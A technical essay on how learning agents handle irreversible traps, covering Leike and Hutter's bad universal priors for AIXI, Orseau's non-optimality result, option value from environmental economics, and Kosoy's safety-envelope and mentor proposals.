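People learned chemistry by experimenting, without assuming that every reaction was reversible. Kosoy has sketched an assumption that tries to capture this. It postulates a sequence of learners $A_0, A_1, A_2, \ldots$, each more powerful than the one before. The weakest, $A_0$, runs for $T_0$ steps and falls into traps at a rate of at most $\epsilon_0$ per step, with $\epsilon_0 T_0$ much smaller than 1. After learning from $A_0$'s observations, $A_1$ also falls into traps only at a small rate $\epsilon_1$, and so on up the sequence. The environment may contain many traps, as long as each stage reveals the ones that the next stage could fall into.

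The risk still adds up across stages. If $\epsilon_0$ is one in a million and $T_0$ is 10,000, the first stage carries a risk of 1 per cent. A hundred stages like that would leave a 37 per cent chance of survival. If the risk instead halves at every stage, the total never exceeds 2 per cent.

Kosoy offered evolution, humanity and the individual person as a possible example of such a sequence, and early experiments with electricity and magnetism as a case where optimism turned out well. This historical evidence is weaker than it seems, because most species have died out and only a civilisation that survived can look back on its record. Nuclear war is a harder case, since nobody can try it on a small scale. Kosoy answers that earlier stages have already taught us enough to avoid it, which is what the assumption requires.

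Kosoy raises two further difficulties. First, any learnable class of environments satisfies a condition of this type, because the successful learning algorithm can itself serve as the first stage. The condition therefore adds something to learnability only if the first learner is limited, for example in computing power. Second, whether one stage's observations are enough for the next depends on the whole prior, so the assumption may be little more than the assumption that the prior is learnable. It does exclude the Heaven or Hell pair, in which no earlier stage could observe anything useful.

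### Simulators, nurseries and spare robots

Engineers can often make the recoverability assumption true. They can train a driving system in a simulator, where it can restart after a crash, or in a part of the real world where mistakes do little harm. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter by lifting it barely off the ground and putting it down a few times, staying low enough that it would land safely if switched off. Replaceable hardware also helps. If 1,000 robots pool their data and one drives off a cliff, the fleet can recover, because it loses only 0.1 per cent of its capacity and the other 999 robots learn about the cliff.

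Plaut and colleagues grant that one could train an agent entirely in a controlled laboratory, but reply that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after its release, and that models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar ones. This seems right. A simulator also contains only the dangers that follow from what its builders put in, so low regret there is no evidence about a trap they did not know of. The fleet is safe only while its robots fail independently. If all 1,000 run the same policy and reach the same kind of cliff on the same day, none is left to learn from it. The pilot, too, must at some point fly the helicopter to a height from which it could not safely fall.

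The assumption may be reasonable for a game-playing program or a warehouse robot. It is harder to justify in work on safety, where it is still common. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study agents that must respect a safety constraint while they learn, and give collisions in autonomous driving and harm to patients among their reasons. They assume a weakly communicating MDP and prove that both the regret and the total violation of the constraint grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$, which improves on an earlier $T^{3/4}$.

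At each step in the model, the agent receives a safety score between 0 and 1, and the long-run average of these scores must not fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, nine steps with a perfect score make up for one step with a score of 0. That is a sensible way to treat wear or discomfort. A fatal collision does not fit the model, because in a weakly communicating MDP the car can always drive on and regain the best average reward.

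## How the choice of universal prior fixes what a Bayesian agent will try

An agent that may be unable to undo a mistake has to judge an untried action by its prior. A universal prior rules out no computable environment, but it is not neutral. Its weights depend on the programming language or, in the formal theory, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can determine nearly everything AIXI does.

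### Why a predictor can ignore the choice of machine

Let $K_U(x)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence $x$ when programs run on machine $U$. A second universal machine $V$ can run $U$'s shortest program for $x$ if it first reads an interpreter, a fixed program that translates from one language to the other. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, then

$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c$$

for every $x$. This is the invariance theorem. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, it makes at most about $K(x)$ errors. If the shortest program has 500 bits on $U$ and the interpreter has 200, switching to $V$ raises the limit from 500 errors to 700. Over a million predictions, the difference hardly matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists in this field therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and prove only theorems that hold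 for all universal machines.

Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), took a similar view of agents, describing the planning horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so every error lowers the weight of the hypotheses that caused it. An agent gets no such correction for an action it avoids. In the earlier example, where $a$ gives 0.6 at every step and $b$ leads to 1 or 0 forever, an agent that gives the good outcome a weight of 0.7 takes $b$. Suppose that on another machine the program for the good environment is one bit longer. Its weight halves relative to the other environment's, which makes it 0.54 after rescaling. The agent now prefers $a$, so it never learns about $b$ and the weight stays at 0.54. If $b$ is good, the extra bit reduces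 the agent's reward by 0.4 at every step, whereas the bound on a predictor's total errors would rise by about one.

### A machine that makes all actions look equal

Leike and Hutter's first construction, the indifference prior, is for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Starting from an ordinary machine $U$, they define a machine $U'$ that treats the first $m$ bits of any program as a key $s$ and the rest as an ordinary program $p$. Before $p$ receives the agent's actions, $U'$ combines them with the key by the XOR operation, which swaps the two actions wherever the key has a 1 and leaves them alone wherever it has a 0:

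$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ XOR } s_{1:t})$$

All $2^m$ keys have the same length and so the same weight. Whatever the agent does, the actions that reach $p$ are equally likely to be any sequence of $m$ bits. The mixture therefore predicts the same rewards for every course of action, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

This prior is less alarming than it looks. The key adds $m$ bits to every program, and the construction stops working if a designer lengthens the agent's lifetime without changing the machine. The prior also hurts predictors, because if no program is shorter than $m$ bits, the bound of $K(x)$ errors permits an error at each of the first $m$ steps.

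### A machine that makes an agent afraid to depart from a policy

The dogmatic prior can enforce any computable policy $\pi$ without such long programs. A designer can build it by giving a universal mixture $\xi$ a small share of the weight and putting the rest on one favoured environment. The result is still universal, because universality requires only that every computable environment has some weight.

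Leike and Hutter favour an environment $\nu$ that punishes disobedience. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ gives every observation and reward the same probability as $\xi$ does. From the first action that departs from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a prior allows.) The theorem concerns any history $h$ in which the agent has always followed $\pi$ and after which $\xi$ predicts a value above $\varepsilon$ for continuing. After such a history, the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one.

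To prove this, start with the agent's belief in $\nu$. Since $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$ on any such history, the updated weight of $\nu$ is

$$w_\nu(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\,\nu(h)}{\frac{1}{2}\,\nu(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

This number does not depend on $h$. The agent never tests the threat while it follows $\pi$, so it believes in the threat as firmly after a million steps as at the start, and the weight of $\xi$ stays at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

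Now compare the agent's options. If it keeps following $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so its value is the one $\xi$ predicts, which is above $\varepsilon$. If it departs, it gets 0 in case $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise:

$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(h,\,\text{depart}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

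Let $\pi$ be the policy of doing nothing. Suppose it earns 0.2 per step, the agent predicts this correctly, and any other action would earn 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent is 91 per cent sure of the threat, so it values departing from $\pi$ at 0.091 at most. Because this is less than 0.2, the agent does nothing forever.

The agent would depart from $\pi$ only if it expected very little future reward from following $\pi$. A single positive reward after a departure would then reduce the weight of $\nu$ to zero, because $\nu$ assigned that reward zero probability.

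The threat must be consistent with everything the agent observes in the meantime. The forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* began with a hell that gives a small fixed reward for outputting 0. A commenter pointed out that AIXI would soon observe different rewards. The commenter's own version copies the ordinary predictions, as $\nu$ does, and produces an agent that outputs "I am stupid" for a very long time.

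Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine can run any ordinary program after reading about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 20 bits for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. Four extra bits would raise the limit on a predictor's errors by about four, but they can determine whether AIXI ever tries anything other than $\pi$. There can therefore be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

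### How much behaviour a dogmatic prior can control

This can happen even when the world is not dangerous. In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm that yields some reward, and in an MDP it can keep AIXI in any loop that does. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct one, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows $\pi$ and averages 1/3, while a coin toss would average 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead escapes, because its expected reward under $\pi$ is near 0 just before each error. Departing from $\pi$ then risks almost no reward, so the agent does it and finds that no hell follows.

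Leike notes that similar beliefs can keep a Bayesian agent from exploring even when its prior contains only ergodic finite MDPs, provided the effective horizon is bounded. No environment in such a prior has a permanent hell, but some can have states that take very long to leave. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 1,000 steps carry 99.996 per cent of the remaining discount weight, so the agent has nearly as much reason to avoid a state that gives no reward for that long as it does a trap.

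For any computable policy $\pi$ and any tolerance, a designer can also choose a single universal prior that brings AIXI's initial value within that tolerance of $\pi$'s in every environment. AIXI only has to copy $\pi$ for one effective horizon, which is 459 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.01. Only finitely many histories are possible in that time, and $\pi$'s expected reward under $\xi$ is positive after each of them. The designer sets $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these expected rewards, and the theorem then guarantees that AIXI copies $\pi$ over the horizon. This works for terrible policies too, but a policy that earns almost no reward requires a smaller $\varepsilon$, and hence more bits.

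### A machine about which nothing can be proved

In the thesis, Leike adds the Gödel prior, which disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to find programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will obtain. At each step, it runs these programs for a limited time and follows the one that predicts the highest reward.

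At step $k$, Leike's machine first spends $k$ steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a promised value of 2, which must be an overstatement because no value exceeds 1. Otherwise it runs the program as usual. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

But a proof that some program never overstates its value would also show that the search never succeeds, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore finds no acceptable program, however large its limits on time, program length and proof length, so it has no policy to follow.

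This failure comes from AIXItl's proof requirement and has little to do with beliefs, since the two machines compute the same thing. Leike describes a simpler approximation of AIXI that needs no proofs and, unlike AIXItl, converges to AIXI as computing time grows.

### What becomes of AIXI's claims to optimality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

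$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\pi}_\nu = V^{\pi}_\xi$$

where the values are those at the start of the agent's life. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, as long as the agent and the test use the same machine.

If AIXI's prior and the test that scores it use different universal machines, AIXI's score can be almost anything. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate a policy that scores close to the minimum. Changing the test while keeping AIXI fixed can also produce a low score. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, and any other first action leads to heaven, where it is always 1. If the test gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight and an ordinary mixture the remaining 1 per cent, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. If the test uses a suitable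 machine, an agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. This seems fair for the mathematical definition, which gives no reason to choose one universal machine over another. But some tests may still be more useful than others, since someone who can defend a particular machine can also defend the ranking it produces.

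Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not depend on the machine, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it. If a rival beat a policy $\pi$ in this sense, the two would have to choose different actions at some history. Some computable environment replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse there, so it cannot beat $\pi$. Leike later extended the proof to policies that randomise. The environment in the argument is a partially observable MDP with finitely many states, so the criterion also fails to distinguish policies in much smaller classes of environments.

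### Why AIXI stops exploring under every universal prior

Asymptotic optimality is more demanding and does not depend on a prior. Hutter's 2000 paper claimed that AIXI had a version of this property for every relevant problem. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter later conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved the conjecture.

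Leike's version of the proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2. The exploratory action sends the agent on a detour without reward and then returns it to where it started. A detour that begins at step $t$ lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight remaining at step $t$ is left. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a detour takes 688 steps if it begins at step 1,000 and 1,375 steps if it begins at step 1,000,000.

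Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in $\mu$. Each time, its true value would be at most $1/t$. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate at those moments would have to approach 0. But the estimate always satisfies

$$V^{*}_\xi(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; w_\mu \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}$$

because AIXI could take the safe action forever, and would then earn 1/2 if $\mu$ is true. The weight of $\mu$ never falls below its starting value $w_\mu$, since $\mu$ predicts everything that happens with certainty. The two requirements conflict, so there is a step $t_0$ after which AIXI never explores again.

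Suppose a second environment is identical to $\mu$ up to $t_0$, but the exploratory action then leads to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI's history is the same in both environments, so it keeps taking the safe action, and its value stays 1/2 below the best available value forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, in which the agent eventually finds its current strategy good enough and expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain.

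Unlike the dogmatic construction, this theorem holds for every universal prior, including whichever one turns out to be most natural. But it is less damaging in that the proof doesn't show that AIXI does badly in any world a designer is likely to care about, because the second environment changes at a moment that depends on when AIXI gives up.

### Would a natural machine help?

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural, and hope their results will guide the search for a better one. But "natural" is hard to define. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, started from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to simulate. He studied a random process in which universal machines repeatedly simulate one another, with shorter interpreters more likely. If the process settled into a stable distribution, that distribution would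 give the weight each machine should have. But Müller proved that no stable distribution exists over the set of all machines. Restricting the set might remove some of the arbitrariness, but someone would still have to choose the restriction.

Another idea is to accept only machines that need short interpreters to and from a trusted reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. A limit on interpreter length could also easily let a dogmatic prior through, though it would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes. By their figures, the dogmatic machine needs only about 4 extra bits to run ordinary programs when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mostly on how complex the reference machine and $\pi$ are, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy.

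*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a universal machine means choosing a way of encoding other machines as strings of bits, and suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine. That may well be right, and a sensible encoding would presumably avoid the most extreme priors, but it would not make the agent's judgement of $b$ correct. In the one-bit example, the agent can take $b$ under one language and refuse it forever under the other, even if neither language is strange.

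Philosophers have discussed the same dependence on the choice of prior in prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) mentions the response that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. For an agent, this response applies only to the consequences of actions it takes. Two AIXIs with different priors may agree perfectly about the consequences of action $a$ and still disagree about those of $b$ for as long as neither takes it.

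### Accepting the prior, or correcting it with data

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, thinks the result is natural and not a real obstacle. In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth argues that a universal prior does not represent pure ignorance, because the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, much as a concept can be simple in one language and clumsy in another. Wyeth considers it reasonable for AIXI to decline to explore when it judges the risk too high, and calls this a "feature not a bug". Whether such caution can protect an agent is a separate question from whether it is optimal. Wyeth adds that the designers can correct false beliefs by giving the agent a suitable history as data, instead of leaving it to discover the effects of its actions itself.

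Hutter's self-optimising theorem establishes, roughly, that a Bayesian agent acts almost optimally on a history produced by some other policy, if that history contains enough information for near-optimal behaviour in every environment of the class. The theorem does not establish that the Bayesian agent would produce such a history itself. Leike reports that it has caused great confusion because Hutter did not state explicitly where the histories come from.

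Leike explains that a single agent cannot combine the two roles by exploring until it knows enough and then switching to Bayes-optimal behaviour, because it would have to know the true environment to know when to switch.

In the dogmatic example, one recorded departure from $\pi$ followed by a positive reward would refute $\nu$. But another universal prior could put most of its weight on an environment where only the second departure is fatal, or only a departure on a particular day. The data would then have to include the specific action the agent expects to be fatal, taken under the conditions in which it expects this.

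Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration. BayesExp, for example, removes the prior's lasting influence by trying actions that look bad under the prior. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these include actions the agent itself considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### How recent papers treat the problem

In an appendix to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain that AIXI need not converge to optimal behaviour, describe the dogmatic prior, and note that some choices of universal machine make Solomonoff's prior itself dogmatic. They recommend Thompson sampling as a remedy. They still list Pareto optimality among AIXI's good properties, although Hutter, one of the coauthors, had helped to prove ten years earlier that every policy is Pareto optimal.

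Other papers repeat the older claims. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) calls AIXI Pareto optimal and self-optimising. The first claim is trivially true, but the self-optimising theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy meets its condition there. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) fixes one universal machine and describes AIXI as formalising an agent that performs optimally across all computable environments. AIXI is optimal on average when environments are weighted by that machine's prior, but Orseau's theorem shows that it is not optimal in every individual environment.

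*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include both Hutter and Orseau, specifies that AIXI is optimal on average. Its overview of the theory says that AIXI solves the exploration problem implicitly and stops exploring once it is certain enough. This describes AIXI's reasoning accurately, but a dogmatic AIXI stops exploring for the same reason, and the overview does not mention dogmatic priors. It gives the usual argument that a fixed-size interpreter makes the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but acknowledges that the choice may matter in practice. It suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on them. If a dogmatic prior deters the agent from departing from $\pi$, those data would have to include departures from $\pi$ made by someone else.

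## Whether a fearful prior is a defect or a protection

AIXI stops exploring in some environments. This is a failure by the standard of Orseau's theorem, because the agent may miss a higher reward forever. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated, so they think giving up "seems like reasonable behavior".

### A Bayesian agent that has tested enough

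Their example has two actions, with steps numbered from 0. Action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or else it never pays at all. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and gives each starting step $i$ the probability

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

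An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. Suppose it instead tries action 1 once, at step 0, keeps to it if it pays and otherwise returns to action 0 for good. The value is then

$$0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.75 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875$$

so an early test is worth making. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Any further test is worth at most

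$$\tfrac{102}{103} \cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \cdot 1 \approx 0.455$$

when the agent makes it, even on the generous assumption that action 1 will already be paying by then if it ever pays. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again.

The agent could have stopped exploring much sooner. After a failure at step $k$, the probability that action 1 will ever yield a reward is $1/(k+3)$, and another test can be worthwhile only if this exceeds 1/11. The agent therefore never tests action 1 again after a failure at step 8 or later. If action 1 starts to yield rewards at step 1,000, the agent will lose 0.5 at every step after that. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing to avoid that loss, whereas a Bayesian agent accepts the risk because it considers the loss improbable.

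Nothing in this example is dangerous, and the agent stops only because a failed test loses it half a unit of reward. Suppose instead that a failed test also destroys the agent with probability $c$, leaving it with 0 forever. The test at step 0 is then worth $0.25 + 0.3375(1-c)$, which is more than 0.5 as long as $c$ is below about 0.26. A Bayes-optimal agent's caution comes only from its prior and its rewards, and with $c = 0.2$ these lead it to accept a 15 per cent chance of destruction for a 25 per cent chance of maximal reward, rather than never test.

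### Using a dogmatic prior as a safeguard

An agent cannot learn from experience to avoid a trap that it can detect only by falling in. Any caution about such a trap has to come from another source, such as the prior.

Leike and Hutter devised the dogmatic prior to show how badly a universal prior can mislead AIXI, but a designer could also use it as a safeguard. In the running example, $a$ gives 0.6 at every step and $b$ leads to either 0 or 1 forever. Let the enforced policy $\pi$ be "always take $a$". With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threat of hell in the environment $\nu$ keeps the agent from ever taking $b$. The agent therefore avoids the trap if $b$ leads to 0, but forgoes an extra 0.4 per step if $b$ leads to 1.

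An agent that copies a safe policy $\pi$ forever adds nothing, because a designer who already has $\pi$ could simply run it. A less restrictive prior avoids this problem. Let $\nu$ punish only the actions on a list of forbidden ones, and otherwise make the same predictions as the ordinary mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter's proof carries over almost unchanged. The agent avoids everything on the list as long as the permitted actions offer a value above $\varepsilon$, and it can learn and improve among the permitted actions. This requires the designer to know which actions to forbid.

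### The value of keeping an option open

Environmental economists have a reason for caution that does not depend on exaggerated fears. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Developing it now gives up the valuable chance to decide later with better information.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the two-period model. Suppose the land yields 4 in the first period if developed and 3 if preserved. In the second period, developed land yields 6 for certain. Preserved land yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, depending perhaps on whether researchers find a medicine in one of its plants. They will know before the second decision.

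Developing now is worth $4 + 6 = 10$. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefit by its average of 5 will expect to develop in the second period anyway. This planner values waiting at $3 + 6 = 9$ and develops now. But the planner will in fact be able to preserve the land if the answer is 10 and develop it if the answer is 0, so waiting is worth $3 + \frac{1}{2}(10 + 6) = 11$. The difference between the two estimates of waiting is the option value:

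$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(B_{\text{pres}}, B_{\text{dev}})\right] - \max\left(\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{pres}}],\, \mathbb{E}[B_{\text{dev}}]\right) = 8 - 6 = 2$$

where $B_{\text{pres}}$ and $B_{\text{dev}}$ are the second-period benefits. The option value is never negative, because a choice made with the information is on average at least as good as one made without it. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk.

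An irreversible action can still be the right one. If developing now yielded 6 in the first period instead of 4, it would be worth 12 in total, more than waiting. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) consider a partly hypothetical case about a perennial wild relative of corn that grows in the Mexican mountains and resists several viruses. They estimate the option value of preserving its habitat at \$328 million. Development is therefore justified only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

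A Bayes-optimal agent already takes option value into account, because its plans allow for what it will know at each later step. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) similarly describes option value as a correction for analyses that ignore future information, not as a separate benefit to add to a correct analysis.

They also point out that the argument depends on information arriving whether or not anyone develops the land. They call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development reveals the answer. In the example, waiting would be worth only 9 if nobody could learn without developing the land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance.

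A learner facing an untried action with no safe warning signs is in this position. As long as it keeps taking $a$, it learns nothing about $b$, so the option to take $b$ later is worth no more than the option to take it now.

Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells. If developing a tenth of the land were enough to reveal the answer, the planner could develop that tenth at once and decide about the rest later, for a total of $0.1 \cdot 10 + 0.9 \cdot 11 = 10.9$. A fleet of robots could experiment like this by risking a few of its members, but a single agent can't, because a trap would catch the whole agent.

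### What an untested fear gets wrong

Arrow and Fisher's planner waits for evidence and then acts on it. An agent with a dogmatic prior keeps following $\pi$, because nothing it observes while doing so weakens its belief in the threat. Even seeing another machine take $b$ safely a thousand times would not weaken that belief, since in $\nu$ the threatened outcome follows only from the agent's own departures from $\pi$.

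The fear is also unrelated to real danger. Leike and Hutter's construction works for any computable policy, including a harmful one. Suppose $\pi$ earns 0.6 per step until step 1,000 and then enters a trap that gives 0.2 per step forever. Even if the agent learns enough to predict this exactly, it will still enter the trap. Following $\pi$ is always worth at least 0.2, while the agent's fear of an imaginary hell makes it value any departure at 0.091 at most.

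Even a dogmatic prior built around a safe policy can fail when the agent most needs it. The theorem holds only while $\xi$ predicts a value above $\varepsilon$ for continuing with $\pi$. A robot's safe policy might be to shelter during storms, earning nothing, and to earn 0.6 per step the rest of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying inside at the start of a 20-step storm is worth $0.6 \cdot 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.073. Leaving could be worth up to 0.091 if $\xi$ predicts high rewards outside. The robot might therefore go out because a long storm lowers the value of staying.

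A designer can postpone this failure by making $\varepsilon$ smaller. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the robot would stay in the shelter through any storm of up to 126 steps. Another remedy is to rescale the rewards so that the robot always receives at least 0.5 while it follows $\pi$. Once it had learned this, it would never expect so little reward from $\pi$ that the fear would lapse.

Kosoy calls the extreme case, in which an agent's fears paralyse it, "Bayesian paranoia". In Kosoy's example, an agent that believes raising its left arm might plausibly send it to hell never raises the arm, and so never learns otherwise. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares paranoia and traps to Scylla and Charybdis, the two sea monsters that Odysseus had to steer between.

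Doing nothing is not always safe. Kosoy adds a time limit to the Heaven or Hell problem, so that anyone who presses neither of the two buttons within a minute goes to hell. According to the OECD chapter, postponing emission cuts avoids unrecoverable spending, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible. If a prior made every action, including inaction, equally likely to be fatal, the threat would give the agent no reason to choose one over another and would only make it care less about the distant future. A fearful prior therefore protects an agent only if it assigns more risk to the actions that are more dangerous.

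### Bayes-optimality as the fallback standard

If asymptotic optimality destroys agents and low regret is unattainable, one could require only that an agent be Bayes-optimal. In an online discussion of Cohen's paper with Hutter, a reader asked Cohen why he had concluded that artificial agents need something like parenting, when he could have recommended Bayes-optimality instead.

Cohen answered that in the simplest form of parenting, the agent being parented is already Bayes-optimal. Bayes-optimality alone determines very little about how much an agent will explore or learn, because that depends on the prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Cohen granted that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and staying safe better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no guarantee that the balance would be right. If parents can guide an agent towards situations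 where learning and safety conflict less, the agent might as well have parents.

This seems right to me as far as universal priors go, but Bayes-optimality has one clear advantage over regret as a standard.

Kosoy points out that whether an environment contains a trap can depend on how one divides up the uncertainty. If the two arrangements of the heaven and hell buttons count as separate environments, half of all agents will lose everything relative to the best policy for their environment. If instead there is one environment, in which a hidden fair coin assigns the buttons, no policy can do better than an even chance, so no agent has any expected regret. The agent's prospects are the same in both cases, and a Bayes-optimal agent treats them the same.

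Kosoy's main objection to the fallback is computational. When a prior contains traps, Kosoy considers an approximation to Bayes-optimality the only obvious natural requirement. But computing a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even for small Markov decision processes, as the numbers of states and hypotheses grow, so no known algorithm can always do it in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is hard because the value of an action depends on what it will reveal, what the agent will do with that knowledge, and so on. With two actions and two possible responses at each step, a 20-step plan has to cover about a trillion histories. Cleverer methods can merge many of these, but not enough to make the general problem easy.

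An agent can avoid most of this work if there are no traps. Thompson sampling has to solve only one environment at a time, and Kosoy notes that it still approaches Bayes-optimal performance as the agent becomes more far-sighted. This shortcut fails when there are traps. Suppose the agent gives a probability of only 1 per cent to the environment in which $b$ is good. A Bayes-optimal agent always takes $a$, but a Thompson sampler takes $b$ as soon as it draws the improbable environment. Because $a$ teaches it nothing, the probability stays at 1 per cent for every draw, and after 69 draws it is more likely than not to have taken $b$. Kosoy therefore sees the central question as which approximations to Bayes-optimality are both natural and feasible when mistakes are permanent.

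### What a protective prior would have to contain

The prior can be imprecise, provided it falls on the correct side of the threshold for each dangerous action and each harmless action that the agent needs. In the running example, the agent avoids $b$ whenever it gives the good outcome a probability below 0.6, so a designer who is unsure whether the true probability is 1 per cent or 30 per cent can still protect it.

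To improve on its initial habits, the agent also needs beliefs that connect safe observations with dangers it has not yet met. Kosoy has proposed such a scheme, called the expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis in the prior comes with a set of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible. As its observations rule out hypotheses, the set of actions it can take may grow.

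Suppose a robot has to carry loads over a bridge that will break above 50, 100 or 200 kilograms, and the robot doesn't know which limit is correct. A load of 50 kilograms is safe in all three cases. If the prior also predicts that the bridge will bend by 4, 2 or 1 centimetres respectively under that load, the robot can learn the limit from a single crossing and then carry as much as the bridge will bear. If the prior predicts the same bending in all three cases, the robot will never carry more than 50 kilograms. Kosoy argues that a designer can check efficiently whether this procedure will find enough safe actions, whereas checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard. It is not yet known what regret bounds the procedure allows.

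A universal prior cannot be the scheme's starting point, because for every action it includes some computable environment in which that action is fatal, so no action is safe under all hypotheses. Someone has to exclude most of these environments or give them negligible weight, and that takes knowledge of the actual world. People rely on such knowledge when they order an unfamiliar dish, unsure whether they will like it but confident that it will not kill them.

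Evolution may have given animals some of this knowledge. In a debate with Kosoy, one critic argued that it is no mystery that creatures have priors suited to their world, since evolution selected the ones that worked from among many. But the creatures with unsuitable priors died, so this method can work for a population but not for a single agent. Even the surviving priors are incomplete. Toddlers explore electrical sockets and busy roads, and they survive because adults stop them.

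The obvious source of an artificial agent's prior is its designers. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that prior knowledge limits the reward anyone can guarantee, so designers cannot expect an agent to be optimal in every world, but they can expect it to do at least as well as their own knowledge allows. The agent should therefore be close to Bayes-optimal under the designers' beliefs rather than under a simple universal prior. The agent would hand doubtful choices to an advisor who already holds those beliefs and learn from what the advisor does, so the designers would not have to write the beliefs out by hand.

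## Delegating doubtful actions to a mentor in finite-state worlds

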